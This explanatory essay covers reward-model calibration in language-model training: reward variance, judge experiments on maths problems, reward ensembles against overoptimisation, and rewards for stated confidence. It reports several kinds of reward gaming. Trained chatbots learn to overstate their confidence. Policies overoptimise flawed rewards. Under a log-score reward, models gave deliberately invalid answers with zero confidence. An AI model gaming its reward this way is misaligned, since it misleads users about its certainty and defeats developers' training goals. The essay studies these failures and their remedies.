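Accuracy still mattered. Of four public reward models tested, training with the highest-variance one raised its own scores most, but that model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise as much. More accurate reward models also typically reached the same true reward with less drift from the starting model. Which public reward model worked best varied with the language model, much as in the RewardBench 2 experiments.

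This result seems at first to conflict with small margins on contested pairs. If a language model gives two responses equally often, the reward variance is a quarter of the squared margin. For a calibrated reward model, the variance is 2.17 on a 95:5 pair and 0.04 on a 60:40 pair. The lower bound on training time would be nearly four times as high if every prompt were like the 60:40 pair as it would be if every prompt were like the 95:5 pair.

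But there is also less to gain on a contested pair. Switching from an even mix of the two responses to always giving the more popular one raises the share of people who get the response they prefer from 50% to 95% on the clear pair, but only to 60% on the contested one. A developer should therefore mostly want slow training on contested pairs, because the clear pairs then have more influence on the language model.

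The result does count against blanket hedging, which shrinks the margins on clear pairs too. If a reward model shrinks all margins equally, the developer can compensate with a smaller $b$ and a higher learning rate. If the reward model gives similar scores to good and bad responses that the language model often writes, neither change will help. High resolution is therefore good for both calibration and teaching the language model.

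All five trained reward models had higher variance than ArmoRM. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the less accurate reward models improved the true reward faster than training on ArmoRM's own scores. With longer training, however, the gains in true reward levelled off sooner and could reverse. Exaggerated margins may therefore help in a short training run, but they are more likely to do harm in a long one.

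### Experiments that vary calibration

The ideal experiment would vary a reward model's calibration while holding its accuracy fixed. The squeezed version of ArmoRM keeps the accuracy fixed, since it ranks responses in exactly the same order as the original. But Razin and colleagues had no human votes to calibrate either version against, so the comparison is about how spread out the rewards are, not how well they agree with people.

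Agnihotri and Kapoor compared two rewards that differed in calibration. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to solve mathematics problems, changing only the source of the reward. Two of the sources were judges built on the same model of about 27 billion parameters, with the same prompt and the same 1,024 labelled examples for calibration. One judge's probability that an answer was correct came from the model's next-word predictions, while the other's came from an extra output layer trained to make decisions.

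| Reward source | Accuracy on MATH500 after training | Judge's ECE during training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random reward | 72.8% | – |
| Judge with next-word probabilities | 75.5% | 14.1% |
| Judge with decision layer | 76.8% | 7.4% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – |

Training with the better-calibrated judge produced a model that was 1.3 points more accurate, but the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1, and each reward had only one training run. Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which judge trains a better model. They also work for the company that built the decision layer.

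The two judges also differed in accuracy. In groups of eight answers with only one correct, the judge with the decision layer ranked the correct answer first 59% of the time, against 52% for the other judge. If the judge with the decision layer has an advantage, better ordering alone could therefore explain it.

Part of the difference in calibration could not have affected training. The judge with next-word probabilities gave average rewards 9 to 13 points below the true success rate, compared with 4 to 6 points for the other judge. The algorithm subtracts each group's average reward, so an error that lowers every reward in a group equally cancels out. In 57% of the groups, the answers were all correct or all wrong, so the model could learn little from either judge's rewards.

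In a follow-up on 1,758 harder problems, the judge's calibration did not transfer. A reward based on the decision layer, with partial credit for correct steps, led to 74.1% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for the answer key, a gap that could be due to chance. The judge's average probability was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor blame this overconfidence for the lower accuracy, since they had calibrated the judge on problems of mixed difficulty. But the rewards also separated correct answers from wrong ones poorly, averaging 0.73 and 0.41, whereas the answer key gives 1 and 0.

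These problems all have right answers, so the experiment can't show what happens on contested pairs. A closer test would keep the order of responses fixed for every prompt and change the margins only where people disagree. It would need $b$ tuned separately for each version, since otherwise any difference might only reflect a poor choice of penalty. Existing reward models could provide a rougher comparison. Thies and colleagues found that calibration on RewardBench 2 tracked the leaderboard score only imperfectly, so it should be possible to find models with similar accuracy and different calibration.

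### Uses that need honest uncertainty

Some uses of a reward model need more than a good ranking of responses, even when the main training algorithm doesn't. The best-known use is guarding against overoptimisation, which Gao and colleagues observed in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes uncertainty estimates, often from several reward models, as a practical way to reduce overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies this approach.

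Suppose three reward models score response A at 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2, and response B at 9, 7 and 2. B has the higher average, 6 against 5, but its scores vary much more between models. If we subtract one standard deviation from each average, A scores 4.8 and B scores 3.1. Training then favours A, whose score is less likely to result from one model's mistake.

The penalty should reflect possible error in the reward models' predictions, not disagreement among people. If half of users love a response and half dislike it, and all the reward models predict this split correctly, there is no error to guard against. Penalising the response would steer the chatbot towards answers that nobody dislikes. The penalty therefore needs a separate estimate of the reward models' uncertainty, like those that *RewardUQ* compares.

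The same distinction matters when a developer chooses which pairs to label next. Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs on which their reward predictors disagreed most. If two equally trusted predictors give a response a 90% and a 10% chance of being preferred, one vote for it should raise the combined forecast from 50% to 82%. If both correctly give it a 50% chance, the forecast should stay at 50% after the vote. A developer who only labels the pairs with the smallest margins could spend most of the budget on pairs where the predictors already agree, correctly, on 50%.

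Developers who send difficult cases to a person need calibrated probabilities only if they have no labelled cases. A rule such as "ask a person when the preference probability is below 80%" fails if the reward model assigns 95% to every response it prefers, because no case is sent to a person. With a few hundred labelled pairs, the developer can set the cut-off as SCOPE does, which requires only a useful ranking of the cases by confidence.

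### A trained model's confidence in its own answers

A chatbot can also state how sure it is of an answer, for example "I'm 90% confident". The calibration of these statements is separate from the calibration of the reward model. If people prefer answers that sound sure, a reward model could predict exactly how many people prefer each response and still lead the chatbot to overstate its confidence.

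*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (ICLR 2025) reports that reward models tend to favour responses that state high confidence, regardless of quality. The chatbot then learns to state high confidence during reinforcement learning. The paper proposes two remedies. One trains the reward model on examples that include stated confidence, so that high confidence raises the scores of good responses and lowers those of bad ones. The other adjusts each reward during reinforcement learning, based on the stated confidence and whether the response scored above the recent average.

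RLCR, the training method in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, is for questions with checkable answers. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, and the reward then falls by the squared gap between the stated confidence and that outcome. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states confidence $q$, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[p(1-p) + (q-p)^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 99% earns 0.21. Under a plain correctness reward, both earn 0.60. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

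The log score lacks this second property. If we subtract the log score instead of the squared gap, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right gets −0.07. An honest answer gets a higher reward than the deliberately wrong one only when it has at least a 65% chance of being right. This explains why invalid answers with zero confidence appeared when *Beyond Binary Rewards* tried the log score.

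Later comparisons suggest that improving calibration can still reduce accuracy. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) tested several rewards that include confidence, such as RLCR. On questions like those used in training, all gave better ECE and AUROC than a plain correctness reward. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, RLCR improved calibration but gave lower accuracy than the plain reward. The paper's own method, C3RL, improved both calibration and accuracy.

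*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) arranged reward schemes from those that encourage overconfidence to those that encourage underconfidence. As the schemes moved towards underconfidence, accuracy generally stayed the same or fell, possibly because the models declined to answer more often. The Brier score and AUROC improved at first, then levelled off or got worse.

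A calibration reward used alone can discourage correct answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) measures a model's confidence in an answer by how many of its other attempts agree with it. Suppose a model answers a hard question eight times, gives eight different answers, and gets one right. None of the answers agree, so the model's confidence in each is zero. That confidence is well calibrated for the seven wrong answers but as badly calibrated as possible for the right one, so the right answer gets the lowest reward and training makes it less likely. The paper therefore adds a point for being correct and gives calibration less weight early in training, when lone correct answers are most common.
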